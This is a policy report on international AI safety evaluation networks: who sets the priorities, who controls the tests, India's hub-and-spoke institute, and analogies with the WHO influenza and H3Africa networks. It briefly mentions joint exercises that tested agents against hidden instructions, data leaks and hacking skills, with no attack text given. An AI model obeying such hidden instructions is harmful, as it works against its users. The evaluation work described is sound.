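The joint exercises are good evidence that openness is useful. Readers can catch the mistakes in the cyber exercise's summary and in the data leakage scores only because the institutes also published detailed results and counts. Published material also helps new institutes, since a team that has never run an agent test can learn more from fifty real transcripts than from a list of good practices.

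The case for restriction is that a leak is permanent. An institute can publish a secret test later if the test turns out to be harmless, but it can't withdraw a working attack or an answer key about pathogens once others have copied it. Each site that holds the material is another place someone could steal it from.

The arguments for openness and for secrecy mostly apply to different material. A network should publish settings, software versions, counts and question-by-question marks by default, because readers need them to find most errors and they give an attacker almost no help. It should restrict access to working attacks, answer keys for hazardous questions and any questions still in use. For ordinary questions, publishing them after they are retired removes much of the conflict. If a network replaces a third of its questions each year and publishes the old ones, as examination boards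 do with past papers, outsiders can inspect every question within three years, although they will find some mistakes late.

Hazardous material can't follow this schedule, so someone outside the team that wrote it has to check it in confidence. If a network chooses checkers only for having the strongest security, they will come from the same few wealthy institutes that write the tests, and other institutes will have to accept results they have no way to question. The network could instead bring a reviewer from a smaller institute to the secure site, which requires travel and a security clearance but doesn't require moving the material.

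## Who sets the priorities and who controls the tests

Someone has to choose the topic, the models and the scoring rule for a joint test before there are any logs to share. An institute can therefore have every log and still have had no say in which harms the test covered.

### Agreement, leadership and money

The Network chooses its topics by agreement among governments, but it began without rules for reaching agreement. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the governments' founding statement in Seoul set no specific goals or mechanisms for working together. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found no formal decision-making procedure and described the Network as closer to a gathering than an organisation. It proposed three criteria for choosing topics: how urgent and important a topic is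 for AI safety, whether government institutes are well placed to work on it, and whether they would achieve more together than separately. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting names AI agents as the next subject but doesn't explain how the members chose it.

When a network needs every member's agreement, no member has to work on a topic outside its mandate, but each government sets its own institute's mandate and can change it. In June 2025, according to NIST, the US commerce secretary told the agency's AI centre to concentrate on the security of AI systems and on voluntary standards. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. A network that needs everyone's agreement is exposed to changes like these in any member.

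Those who fund the work can also set its agenda. The Network's launch meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that research on AI-generated content received more than $11 million. Yet none of the three joint exercises tested AI-generated content, so the research funding and the joint tests followed different priorities.

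Within an exercise, the lead institute has the most influence because it turns a broad topic into test instruments. The institutes in the multilingual exercise discussed which kinds of harm to include, but Singapore wrote the annotation guide and built the program that calculated the scores. That guide required the Cantonese annotator to accept an answer about making fake news videos.

In a central programme such as AILuminate, one organisation makes all these choices, and other institutes can only decide whether to take part. A network can give its members more say by inviting proposals and letting members help choose.

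### How psychologists choose shared studies

The Psychological Science Accelerator has used open proposals since its early days. *The Psychological Science Accelerator* (Moshontz, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) describes the original procedure, and the network's *How to Submit* gives the current one.

The network first works out how many studies it can run. *Study Capacity Policy* (Forscher, Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) requires two yearly reports, one on how many participants the laboratories can recruit and the other on how many hours of administrative work are available. The network's elected leaders use these reports when they vote on the number of places for new studies.

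Researchers then submit a hypothesis, a method and an analysis plan. A selection committee hides their names, and applicants who belong to the network, along with their close colleagues, take no part in judging any proposal in that round. The committee removes proposals that are weak or that the laboratories couldn't carry out, and sends the rest to reviewers. In 2018, each proposal had ten reviewers: six from the network's committees, two other members and two outsiders. The number now ranges from five to ten.

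All members can rate the proposals. In 2018, the director also asked laboratories whether they were willing and able to collect the data, which showed whether a study had enough support before anyone spent money on it. The selection committee, which Social Science Space describes as five researchers, then makes the final choice, so members only advise on individual studies. Eftekhari (2026) reported in the January 2026 issue of the network's newsletter that the latest call had produced four projects.

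The policy also limits funders' influence. A funder may propose a special place for studies on a certain topic, but the elected leaders must find a compelling reason to grant it, such as money that would help the network pursue its own aims. They also consider how many ordinary studies it would displace. They should be wary of a proposal that gives an outsider undue power over decisions, focuses too heavily on Western concerns or reserves the results for the funder. An AI network could apply the same rules to a member that offers to pay for a test.

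But open proposals don't give every region equal influence. The Einstein Foundation (2022) counted 2,468 members in 73 countries, with about two thirds in Western Europe and North America and 2%, or roughly 50 people, in Africa. If all ratings count equally, a topic that matters mainly in Africa needs support from many people who will never encounter it. The leaders could also help by granting such a topic a special place, which they may do to advance the network's values, including diversity.

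Moshontz and colleagues acknowledge that their network may reject good questions because it favours studies that need no expensive or unusual equipment. An AI network with the same procedure would probably reject tests that needed a closed model or a great deal of computing power, unless a wealthy member offered to supply them. Hiding applicants' names would achieve little among ten institutes, because members would guess who had proposed a test from its topic and language, as with a test of mobile-payment fraud in Kiswahili.

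### Who did what in the joint exercises

Adan and colleagues developed PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), a framework for assessing how much control an evaluator has. Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, and design authority has two levels. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it. An institute with content authority adds tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules.

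Access means the terms on which an evaluator can use models and computing power, such as for how long and whether the evaluator can renew the arrangement. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its tests, run and repeat them, and publish the results without needing approval from whoever supplies the resources.

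Adan and colleagues name each way of dividing power. An evaluator with neither kind of authority is in an "extractive collaboration". One that controls only the design is in "dependent innovation", and one that runs tests designed by others is in "execution without design". An evaluator that controls both has "constrained independence", since it may still run short of money.

They then coded the role of every member institute in the three published joint exercises. Ten institutes and three exercises would make 30 records, but the United States missed the last exercise, which leaves 29. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so seven records are blank and the findings are based on the other 22.

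| Institute | November 2024 pilot | February 2025 exercise | July 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| UK | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| US | Led, ran models | Advised on cyber analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Co-led, ran models | Translation, marking, analysis |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
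| France | Not documented | New cyber test, marking, analysis | New tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translation, marking, analysis | New test variations, ran models |
| EU | Not documented | Advised on cyber analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Translation, marking, analysis | Translation, marking, analysis |
| Kenya | Not documented | Marking, analysis | New tasks, translation, marking, analysis |

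Institutes ran models in all eight recorded cases where they led an exercise, but in only five of the 14 where they took part without leading. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented model run in any exercise. Canada is rich, so national income alone can't explain the difference.

Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 exercises, from marking and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Among the institutes that weren't leading, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. However, Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring rules, so Kenya had gained authority over the content of tests but not over the framework or infrastructure.

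### From divided control to dependence

Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't make an institute independent. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test needs both a design and resources such as computing power and model access, and different institutions can control them.
2. The Network's exercises divide this control. The lead institutes have both kinds of authority, while several other members supply only languages, tasks or analysis.
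3. An institute that doesn't control the resources can't repeat the test on its own or apply it to the next model.
4. Such an institute also has a reason to avoid findings that might cost it future access.

Extra resources may therefore let an institute contribute more to each exercise, but they won't make it less dependent if they come on the same terms.

The published records can't show why an institute didn't run models, which weakens the second premise. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that a missing role may simply be unreported, and that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise. In their own coding, Japan ran models in February 2025 but has no recorded run in July, and the United States ran them in the pilot but only advised in February. Both could clearly run models, so the lack of a recorded run is weak evidence that an institute was unable to do so.

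France, South Korea and the EU moved in the other direction. They had no recorded runs in February but ran models in July. Among the institutes that weren't leading, the number running models rose from one of seven to four of seven. A future exercise could settle whether the remaining division of roles is voluntary by reporting which institutes asked to run models and what answer they received.

The third premise is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that their evidence also supports it, since design authority alone never produced more than "partial" independence in the twelve African projects they also studied. But their coding rules guarantee this result, because a team without infrastructure authority could not score above "partial". That rating describes a team that controls design and publication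 but depends on resources that someone else can withdraw, while "high" also requires control over running the test.

To test the claim properly, researchers would need to measure an outcome separately, such as how often an institute corrects its partners' errors or how long it keeps testing new models. The joint exercises provide a few examples, some of which reflect well on the Network. Canada's institute had no recorded model runs, yet its Farsi team warned that the agents seemed to resist hidden instructions only because they were incompetent. Japan's institute had none in July 2025, but it published the marks that show how far off a judge model's seemingly correct total was.

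These examples also count against the fourth premise. Adan and colleagues report no case of a lead institute blocking a partner's findings, but this is only weak reassurance because self-censorship leaves no record. The Canadian team also had no documented way to rerun the agents and check its explanation.

Adan and colleagues also observe that the automated judges in the July 2025 exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little or no control over the instruments. They don't claim that the lack of control caused the unreliability, and the February exercise suggests that the relationship is less simple. In that exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise, and only rarely in Kiswahili.

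Running the tests centrally also removes differences in software and settings, a benefit the framework doesn't measure. But a fault in Singapore's system could change every score without anyone noticing.

A small rerun would reduce this risk and give a partner some practice. Running each of Kenya's ten tasks once with each agent in each language, English and Kiswahili, would take only 40 runs. Half of these would use the open-weight agent, so Kenya could do them without a company's permission. Comparing the transcripts with Singapore's would provide a modest check on the central system and show whether Kenya could run the tests itself.

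### Dropping "safety" from the name

Control over priorities became a public issue when the Network changed its name in December 2025. The UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust is vital to AI adoption. Its press release uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name. By contrast, the members said in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) that they aimed to advance AI safety, understand the risks and suggest ways to minimise harm. Hersey and Yoo (2025) saw a draft document before the announcement and reported that it described the change as a "re-focus".

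Most of the criticism concerns a wider trend. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), which appeared shortly before the Network's change, argued that Britain had moved away from safety to match American priorities, citing the renaming of the British institute among other examples. *Position* (2026), a paper about verifying safety claims, considers the titles of the international AI summits, which changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It accepts that each change had its own cause but sees a common move away from checking for catastrophic risks before models are released.

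Later events in the United States fit that reading. NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and The National (2026) reported that the agency linked the change to new goals, including innovation and adoption.

The narrower focus also has arguments in its favour. Around the time of the Network's launch, the Atlantic Council advised it to adopt a technical mandate that avoided contentious policy debates. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership of the renamed Network among American policies that include safety measures. A neutral name may make it easier for the United States to stay, although neither the British nor the American government gave that as a reason.

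The Network's joint work has changed more clearly than its members' statements suggest. The 2024 pilot used general tests, but both exercises in 2025 tested for harms. Since the Network changed its name, its members have produced a guide that leaves out tests of refusals and safeguards, and have published no joint exercise. The new name probably didn't cause all of this, because the last exercise took place five months before the change and the United States did not take part in it.

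Individual members have continued to test for harms. Singapore and South Korea tested agents for data leaks, and Britain and the United States tested a Chinese model's hacking skills. Critics therefore have a stronger case about the Network's output than about its members' work. But all four countries have institutes that can run models themselves. Kenya's fraud tasks reached other countries through a Network exercise, so Kenya would lose more than those four if testing moved to pairs of well-equipped institutes.

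The use of risk models is still an open question for the Network. Precisely measuring an ability that nobody has connected to a harm may be good science, but it does little to help a government decide whether a model is safe. Singapore's July 2026 paper on testing whole AI systems discusses identifying the relevant risks. If the Network's planned guidance on agents does the same, the change of name will matter less than critics fear.

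### A common core with local additions

Institutes need a shared agenda and method to compare their scores, since results from different tasks can't be ranked against each other. But tests are more relevant locally when each institute sets its own priorities, because a fraud that is common in Nairobi may be unknown in Seoul. A network can combine the two approaches by giving every institute the same core tasks and letting each add its own.

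Suppose two institutes test the same model on 200 tasks each, of which 120 are common and 80 are local:

| Institute | 120 common tasks | 80 local tasks | All 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 84% |

The combined scores differ by 16 points, although the model did equally well on the tasks that both institutes used. The network should therefore publish the core and local scores separately. For a model that scores 80%, the core score has a 95% margin of error of about 7.2 points, compared with about 5.5 for a score on 200 common tasks. This loss of precision seems acceptable in exchange for learning that the model handles half of A's local cases badly.

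Local tasks can also be useful elsewhere, as Kenya's fake-link task was in Telugu. Each year, members could propose their best local tasks for the common core and choose among them using a procedure like the psychologists'.

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead the work, including the scoring, on at least one type of harm or family of tasks. Results can stay comparable if everyone follows the leader's rules. For example, Kenya could write the fraud rubric for all the languages, and South Korea could write the one for data leaks. The network would still have one method per topic, but the same institute would no longer write every method. An inexperienced leader's mistake would affect everyone's tests, so another institute should try out each rubric first.

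Their other conditions include direct access to models and computing power, written terms that last several years, and the right to publish separately and to keep using the shared datasets. They applied these conditions to the July 2025 exercise and judged that Kenya had a partial role in its design and no direct access to infrastructure. They found no published terms for how long Kenya's access would last.

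Members could also take turns coordinating the whole network. *Safer together*, which the think tank The Future Society wrote before the Network's first meeting, compares three kinds of secretariat. A rotating one spreads influence over the agenda, but priorities may drift and the network may lose knowledge at each handover. A permanent one in a single country is more stable, though other members may suspect it of bias. An international organisation such as the OECD would bring wider legitimacy and shared funding, but might respond slowly and pay less attention to the most advanced models.

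Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested giving permanent seats to the most developed institutes, probably those of Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating seats to other core members. Countries just beginning work on AI safety could join working groups but not vote. This might speed up decisions, but it would give the countries with the least infrastructure the least say over priorities. So far, only the British and American institutes have led the Network.

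Taking turns as coordinator would not by itself change who controls the tests, because a coordinator can set a meeting's agenda without running a model. Leading an exercise requires computing power, model access and engineers. If the role of lead rotates but the equipment doesn't, a small institute will have to either decline its turn or ask a larger one to do the work. To avoid this, the network would need to lend the small institute the equipment during its turn and give the institute's staff control over it.

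Some countries may prefer to set their own agenda. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes the launch of a separate group that wants developing countries to have more influence on international AI governance. Such a group could focus on the harms that matter most to its members without first persuading richer governments. Its results would be hard to compare with the Network's unless the two shared some core tasks and at least one institute ran them in both.

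## How hub-and-spoke programmes work

Governments also use hub-and-spoke designs within a single country, where the hub can pay its partners and attach conditions to the money. India chose this design for its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, and Canada and South Korea have built variants of it. These programmes are too new to show what happens to the spokes after ten years, but the World Health Organization's influenza network and a genomics programme in Africa are old enough to show this.

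### What moves between the hub and the spokes

Suppose a government wants to know whether chatbots help with fraud in eight languages. Its hub has money and a few engineers, while eight universities have native speakers who know the local frauds. The work could go like this:

1. The hub defines fraud, writes the rubric and pays each university.
2. Each university writes 100 requests in its own language, with English translations.
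3. The hub removes duplicates and sends unclear requests back.
4. The hub runs the models on all 800 requests, or lends the universities computing time and model access so that they can do it.
5. The universities mark the answers, among which the hub has hidden some with known marks.
6. The hub combines the marks, and each university checks the figures for its language before publication.

Who carries out step 4 determines most of what the universities learn. If the hub runs everything, a university could take part for five years without having to find out why a run failed. If the universities run the models, the country needs engineers at all eight universities and has to keep eight sets of software consistent.

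A spoke's dependence is easiest to judge by asking what it could still do if the hub closed:

| The hub supplies | Without it, a spoke can still |
|---|---|
| Money | Work until its own funds run out |
| Computing power | Run small open-weight models, if it has machines |
| Access to closed models | Test the versions that any customer can buy |
| A common method | Use the last version, which will go out of date |
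| Quality checks | Exchange results with another spoke |

The spokes have some power too. For example, a hub that loses its only group of Telugu speakers can't mark answers in Telugu, no matter how much computing hardware it has.

### India's plan

*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) describes a disagreement among Indian experts over whether India should have an AI safety institute. Some wanted technical expertise the government lacked and a say in global norms, while others feared another regulatory bureaucracy. Chaudhuri suggested a shared hub, perhaps at a leading technical university, that would let researchers from countries such as Kenya use Indian laboratories and cheap computing power but would not assign them tasks.

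A month later, Sahiba (2024) argued in *India's AI Safety Institute* for a hub that would coordinate the work and set the agenda, with spokes drawn from companies, universities, civil society and government. The institute would focus on how people use AI in fields such as health care and finance, and would need good funding and leading researchers.

The government adopted the hub-and-spoke structure. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced that universities and companies would join the hub by taking on projects under "Safe and Trusted AI", one of the seven pillars of the national IndiaAI Mission. The Mission would "incubate" the institute. It had already chosen eight projects, and it opened a second round on subjects such as deepfake detection and tools for stress-testing AI systems.

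In May 2025, the government added a second way to take part. IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners of the institute, each with its own "cell" to carry out work the institute assigned. Applications closed on 9 July, a month later than planned.

An applicant for a project proposes a piece of research for the government to accept or reject, whereas a cell applies first and receives its work afterwards. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the institute would allocate work by the partner's expertise, the areas it had offered to cover, its detailed proposals, the make-up of its cell and the institute's own work plan. Testing and evaluation is one of seven areas of work, and metrology, the science of measurement, is another. The hub can also move a cell to another subject as AI changes. This suits a fast-moving field, but it makes it hard for a university to build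 up a speciality over several years.

Spokes must meet demanding terms. Kumar reports in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* that a partner must pay at least half of a project's cost and cannot use the grant to buy hardware. Each cell needs at least three technical staff, one of whom works at the ministry in New Delhi, and a leader with more than ten years' experience in AI.

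Having a member of each cell at the ministry should help the hub understand its partners' work, but a cell with the minimum of three technical staff would have only two left at its own institution. The ban on buying hardware prevents a dozen universities from each buying processors that stand idle, but it works only if the hub supplies computing power. India could do so, because the January announcement also covered more than 18,000 graphics processors available through cloud companies. However, the call does not guarantee partners any of that capacity, and they must already have suitable infrastructure. These terms favour well-equipped institutions, which may not be the ones with the best knowledge of smaller languages.

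Start-ups and other companies can also become partners. They know how people use AI products, but a company could help write a benchmark and later sell a product that the government judges by that benchmark. The institute would need to keep each company out of tests of its own and its competitors' products.

### What India had delivered by late 2026

Official descriptions of the institute's status conflict. The May 2025 call treated it as established, and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as "working to build AI safety, security, and trust". But a government statement from late July, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance Through Collaboration and Innovation*, says the institute "is being established". In October, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that more projects would follow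 the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Most likely, the Mission has been doing some work in the institute's name before setting it up as a separate body. That would also explain why the Hindustan Times published a call for India to get an institute 20 months after the minister had announced one.

| | Plan | Public record by October 2026 |
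|---|---|---|
| Hub | An institute to research, set standards and test AI systems | Announced, but not formally constituted |
| Spokes | Partner institutions with their own cells | No partners named |
| Research projects | Indian tools for safe and trusted AI | 13 projects selected |
| Evaluations | Tests of AI systems and Indian benchmarks | No evaluation published under the institute's name |

The government may have chosen partners or tested models without announcing it. The projects are the clearest output, but they belong to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, so they aren't evidence that the cells are working. The first round drew more than 2,000 responses for eight places. In the second, the government chose five projects from more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). India therefore has plenty of people who want to do this research, though the number of proposals doesn't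 measure their quality.

The projects also tend to develop tools for building and auditing AI systems, such as ways to reduce bias, protect privacy or make a model forget something it has learned. Vikaspedia mentions tools for assessing fairness and an open-source framework for auditing algorithms with public participation. Some of these tools could be used in an evaluation, but a fairness tool doesn't measure whether an agent can break into a computer.

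At the October event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Tests in Indian languages do exist, but India has missed out by not being a member of the Network. In the Network's joint exercises, it was Canada's institute that supplied the knowledge of Telugu that exposed the fake-link fraud.

Money is one likely constraint. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the Mission's five-year budget. The whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets ₹20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees), or 0.2% of the ₹10,371.92 crore total. Computing capacity gets 223 times as much, and overheads and contingencies get five times as much.

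Ten cells with three technical staff each would need 150 staff-years over five years. Spending the pillar's whole budget on them would provide about 1.4 million rupees per staff-year, or roughly $15,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. Partners would at least double that sum by paying their half, but nothing would remain for the 13 projects, the hub's own staff or access to models. The government could bring in money from other pillars, most obviously for computing power. Without that money, the budget can support a small research programme but not a national testing service.

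### Canada and South Korea

Canada's government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, around fifteen times the budget of India's whole pillar. It gave much of the research to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that already brought together scientists from many universities. CIFAR received C$27 million to run a programme of independent research, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, handles projects that the government directs.

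CIFAR had coordinated Canada's national AI strategy with three AI institutes since 2017 (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto), so it didn't have to recruit partners before research could begin. In 2025, its safety programme started funding short "catalyst" projects and larger teams, including one on AI-generated evidence in courts and another on bias against dialects. Researchers propose the projects, so the spokes have more influence over what is studied than an Indian cell would.

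This arrangement suits alignment research, which benefits when separate groups pursue different ideas. It does less to make evaluations comparable, because two professors with separate grants have no reason to use the same prompts, software or scoring. Canada's lack of documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises fits this pattern, since a country can fund AI safety research well without showing that its institute can run a joint test.

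South Korea placed its institute, which also opened in November 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory, so the hub had an established technical organisation behind it from the start. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to support it. By July 2025, the institute was running models in a joint exercise, and it later built its own environment for testing data leaks with Singapore. These results suggest that a hub benefits from having its own engineers. They provide little evidence about the consortium, because the published tests don't show what most of its members contributed.

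Canada already had a research network and South Korea already had a public laboratory when they began their programmes, while India chose to create a hub and recruit its spokes at the same time. That choice may have contributed as much to India's slow start as its small budget did.

### The influenza network

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a much larger hub-and-spoke system since 1952, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. Its spokes are about 150 national influenza centres in more than 120 countries. Each national centre collects samples from patients, identifies the viruses and sends some of them, especially unusual ones, to one of a few WHO collaborating centres. In 2024, these included laboratories in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. The collaborating centres compare viruses from many countries and supply the national centres with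 materials for their tests.

Twice a year, once for each hemisphere, experts use the results to recommend which strains vaccines should contain. No country could make this choice well alone, because the strain that causes next winter's epidemic may be spreading elsewhere. The national centres also benefit each year, because the recommendation affects the vaccines their own populations receive.

Since 2007, the WHO has checked the spokes' accuracy through a form of proficiency testing, in which laboratories have to identify the viruses in panels of unlabelled samples.

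Some of these checks would be harder for an AI hub. Staff at a collaborating centre can examine a virus from Kenya without speaking Kiswahili, but checking a Kiswahili test item requires a second group of Kiswahili speakers. An important language should therefore have two spokes, or at least one reviewer outside the spoke that wrote the items.

The influenza network's worst dispute was over what the spokes received in return for their samples. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories. It objected that companies could use freely shared viruses to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Withholding the samples posed a serious health risk because Indonesia was then among the countries with the most human cases.

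In response, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, which replaced an appeal for goodwill with written obligations for countries and manufacturers. Countries agreed to share viruses that could cause a pandemic, while manufacturers that use the network pay towards its costs and promise benefits such as a share of their vaccines in a pandemic. The agreement took four years to reach, and nobody will know whether companies will deliver the vaccines on time until there is a flu pandemic.

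Good coordination also can't remove every delay. Manufacturers need months to make a flu vaccine, so the experts must choose the strains well before winter. In the 2014–15 season, a changed H3N2 strain spread after they had chosen, and US health officials estimated that the vaccine was only about 19% effective. AI hubs have a similar problem when a developer releases a new model while the spokes are still marking answers from the old one.

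### H3Africa and its bioinformatics network

Human Heredity and Health in Africa, or H3Africa, set out to build research capacity as well as produce results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Wellcome, a British charity, funded it from 2012 to 2022. They gave grants directly to researchers at African institutions, who led their own studies of diseases and genes. Before this, African scientists had often collected samples for foreign teams that did the analysis and wrote the papers.

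In one study, published in *Nature* in 2020, the programme's researchers analysed the genomes of 426 people from 50 ethnolinguistic groups and found more than three million previously undescribed genetic variants.

Studies like this need specialists in bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data. Few African institutions had enough of them, so the programme paid for H3ABioNet, a network of around 30 groups, or nodes, led from the University of Cape Town. The centre organised training, shared software and technical support, while the nodes taught students and helped nearby research projects.

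*Designing a course model for distance-based online bioinformatics training in Africa* (Gurwitz, Aron et al., 2017) describes how the network taught with few experts and unreliable internet connections. Specialists recorded their lectures in advance. Local classrooms downloaded the recordings, watched them together and put questions to the lecturers by video link. The first course, in 2016, lasted three months and enrolled 364 people at 20 institutions in ten countries, an average of 18 per classroom. A central team could hardly have taught that many people in person for that long. A network for AI safety evaluations could teach log analysis or scoring the same way.

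Showing that a node can do demanding work is harder than teaching beginners. The network wrote assessment exercises to test this, in which a node received standard procedures and practice data before analysing a test dataset. *Assessing computational genomics skills* (Jongeneel, Achinike-Oduaran and colleagues, 2017) reports the experience of three groups that took part, and acknowledges that many nodes had so far declined. A node had little to gain from a test that might expose its weaknesses, and its staff already had other work. An AI hub that makes its quality checks voluntary should expect many nodes to decline too.

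H3Africa's main grants ended in 2022, but some of the expertise moved to a programme the NIH had already started on data science for health in Africa, where the Cape Town team leads a data platform. This is better than closure, although the new programme depends on one of the same funders. Nodes without a part in it had to find their own money. Before a government copies the design, it needs to know how many nodes could still analyse a genome three years after the grants stopped, which is much harder to establish than how many people enrolled in a course.

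### How the design fails and what can be done

The hub can become a bottleneck. Suppose twelve spokes each send it four sets of results a year, and its staff need two weeks to check each set. They can check only 26 of the 48 sets each year, so after two years they are 44 sets behind, and a new result waits about 20 months. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model. If the hub checks a random third of the results in full, it needs only 16 checks a year. The influenza network avoids the problem by dividing the work among several collaborating centres.

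India's hub is not yet fully set up, and it has already delayed its spokes. Organisations that applied by July 2025 to become partners had waited 15 months when Shrivastava made further projects conditional on the institute being formally constituted. The Mission already runs the project grants, so it could start two or three cells on small trial tasks in the meantime. That would also let it test its conditions before applying them to everyone.

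Some spokes end up supplying only data. The influenza network and H3Africa address this problem differently. The influenza network gives its members a written claim to benefits but leaves most of the advanced analysis at a few centres. H3Africa put African researchers in charge of studies and trained people to analyse the results. For an AI spoke that wants only to protect its own population, a guaranteed warning about dangerous models may be enough. A spoke that wants to develop its own evaluations needs an arrangement like H3Africa's, which costs more and produces results more slowly.

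Quality will vary between spokes. India allocates work based on expertise and proposals, which are reasonable grounds for a first choice but don't measure how accurately a spoke works. A hub could send every spoke 50 prepared answers with known marks and ask any spoke that gets three or more wrong to retrain its annotators. If errors are independent, the hub would flag a spoke that mismarks 10% of answers about 89% of the time, and would wrongly flag one that mismarks 2% about 8% of the time. With only 20 answers, the hub would catch the weaker spoke just 61% of the time, even if it flagged any spoke with two or more mistakes.

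H3ABioNet's experience suggests that spokes should have to pass such a check before starting their next task, and that those that fail should get help. If the only consequence of failing is losing money, spokes will try to avoid the check or coach their staff for it. The hub should also take the check and publish its own result, since an error by the hub affects every spoke.

Finally, the hub can lose its funding or its access to models. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that an Indian parliamentary committee noted a 50% cut in the IndiaAI Mission's funds for 2026–27. The committee also criticised the ministry for failing to use money it already had, so slow spending may partly explain the cut. The report doesn't show how much of the cut fell on the safety pillar, but the pillar is so small that sparing it would cost the Mission almost nothing.

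India's rule that partners pay half the cost gives some protection here, because a cell with its own money can survive a bad year at the hub. But the rule also shuts out institutions that can't afford their half. A sliding scale would be fairer: a rich company would pay most of its costs and a small state university would pay little.

Having more than one hub helps only if the hubs don't fail together. If two hubs have different funders, each with a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and the funders decide independently, the chance of losing both is 4%. If both hubs rely on the same funder, it is still 20%. The influenza network has collaborating centres under several governments, so it did not lose all its advanced laboratories when the United States left the WHO in January 2026. AI hubs are harder to make independent, because the British institute's loss of access in 2026 could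 have happened to any hub that relied on the same American companies. Spokes can prepare for losing a hub by keeping copies of the test items, the code and at least one open-weight model, and by running the whole test without the hub once a year.

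## What a country without a frontier laboratory can build

A small institute can do some kinds of safety work with an ordinary customer account and a few hundred dollars, but other kinds require a developer's consent and premises secure enough for a dangerous model.

| Kind of work | Computing power | Model access | Staff | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests through a public interface | The supplier's | Customer account | One or two engineers | Keep questions secret |
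| Safety tests in local languages | The supplier's or a rented machine | Customer account or open weights | Native speakers, subject experts | Protect confidential cases |
| Agent tests in isolated environments | The same, plus servers for simulated tools | Customer account or open weights | Engineers who can build environments and read logs | Block the internet, watch the runs |
| Interpretability and training experiments | Rented or owned graphics processors | Downloaded parameters | Machine-learning researchers | Guard any model stripped of its safeguards |
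| Tests before release | The developer's or a secured cluster | The developer's consent | A large specialist team | Protect the unreleased model and dangerous findings |

Interpretability research looks inside a model to find out how it produces its answers, which is why it needs the parameters.

### What the work costs

Suppliers charge for automated tests by the token. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents trace faults in physical systems, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and MiniMax-M2.7 at $0.30 and $1.20. The earlier example of tuning 20 prompts and then running the final evaluation takes 9,138 answers. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, that costs about $297 with GPT-5.5 and $12 with MiniMax-M2.7. If GPT-5.5 reasons at greater length and writes 10,000 tokens per question, the cost rises to about $2,800.

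In a local-language test, people cost more than the model. At the same prices and answer length, 700 answers from GPT-5.5 cost $23. Two native speakers who each spend three minutes on every answer need 70 hours in total, which costs $1,050 at an assumed $15 an hour. Models often split less common languages into more tokens, but even tripling the tokens would add less than $50.

Agents cost more to evaluate because one attempt can take hundreds of steps. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine tests, an average of $1.84 each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that putting one agent through GAIA, a test for general assistants, costs anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for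 $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

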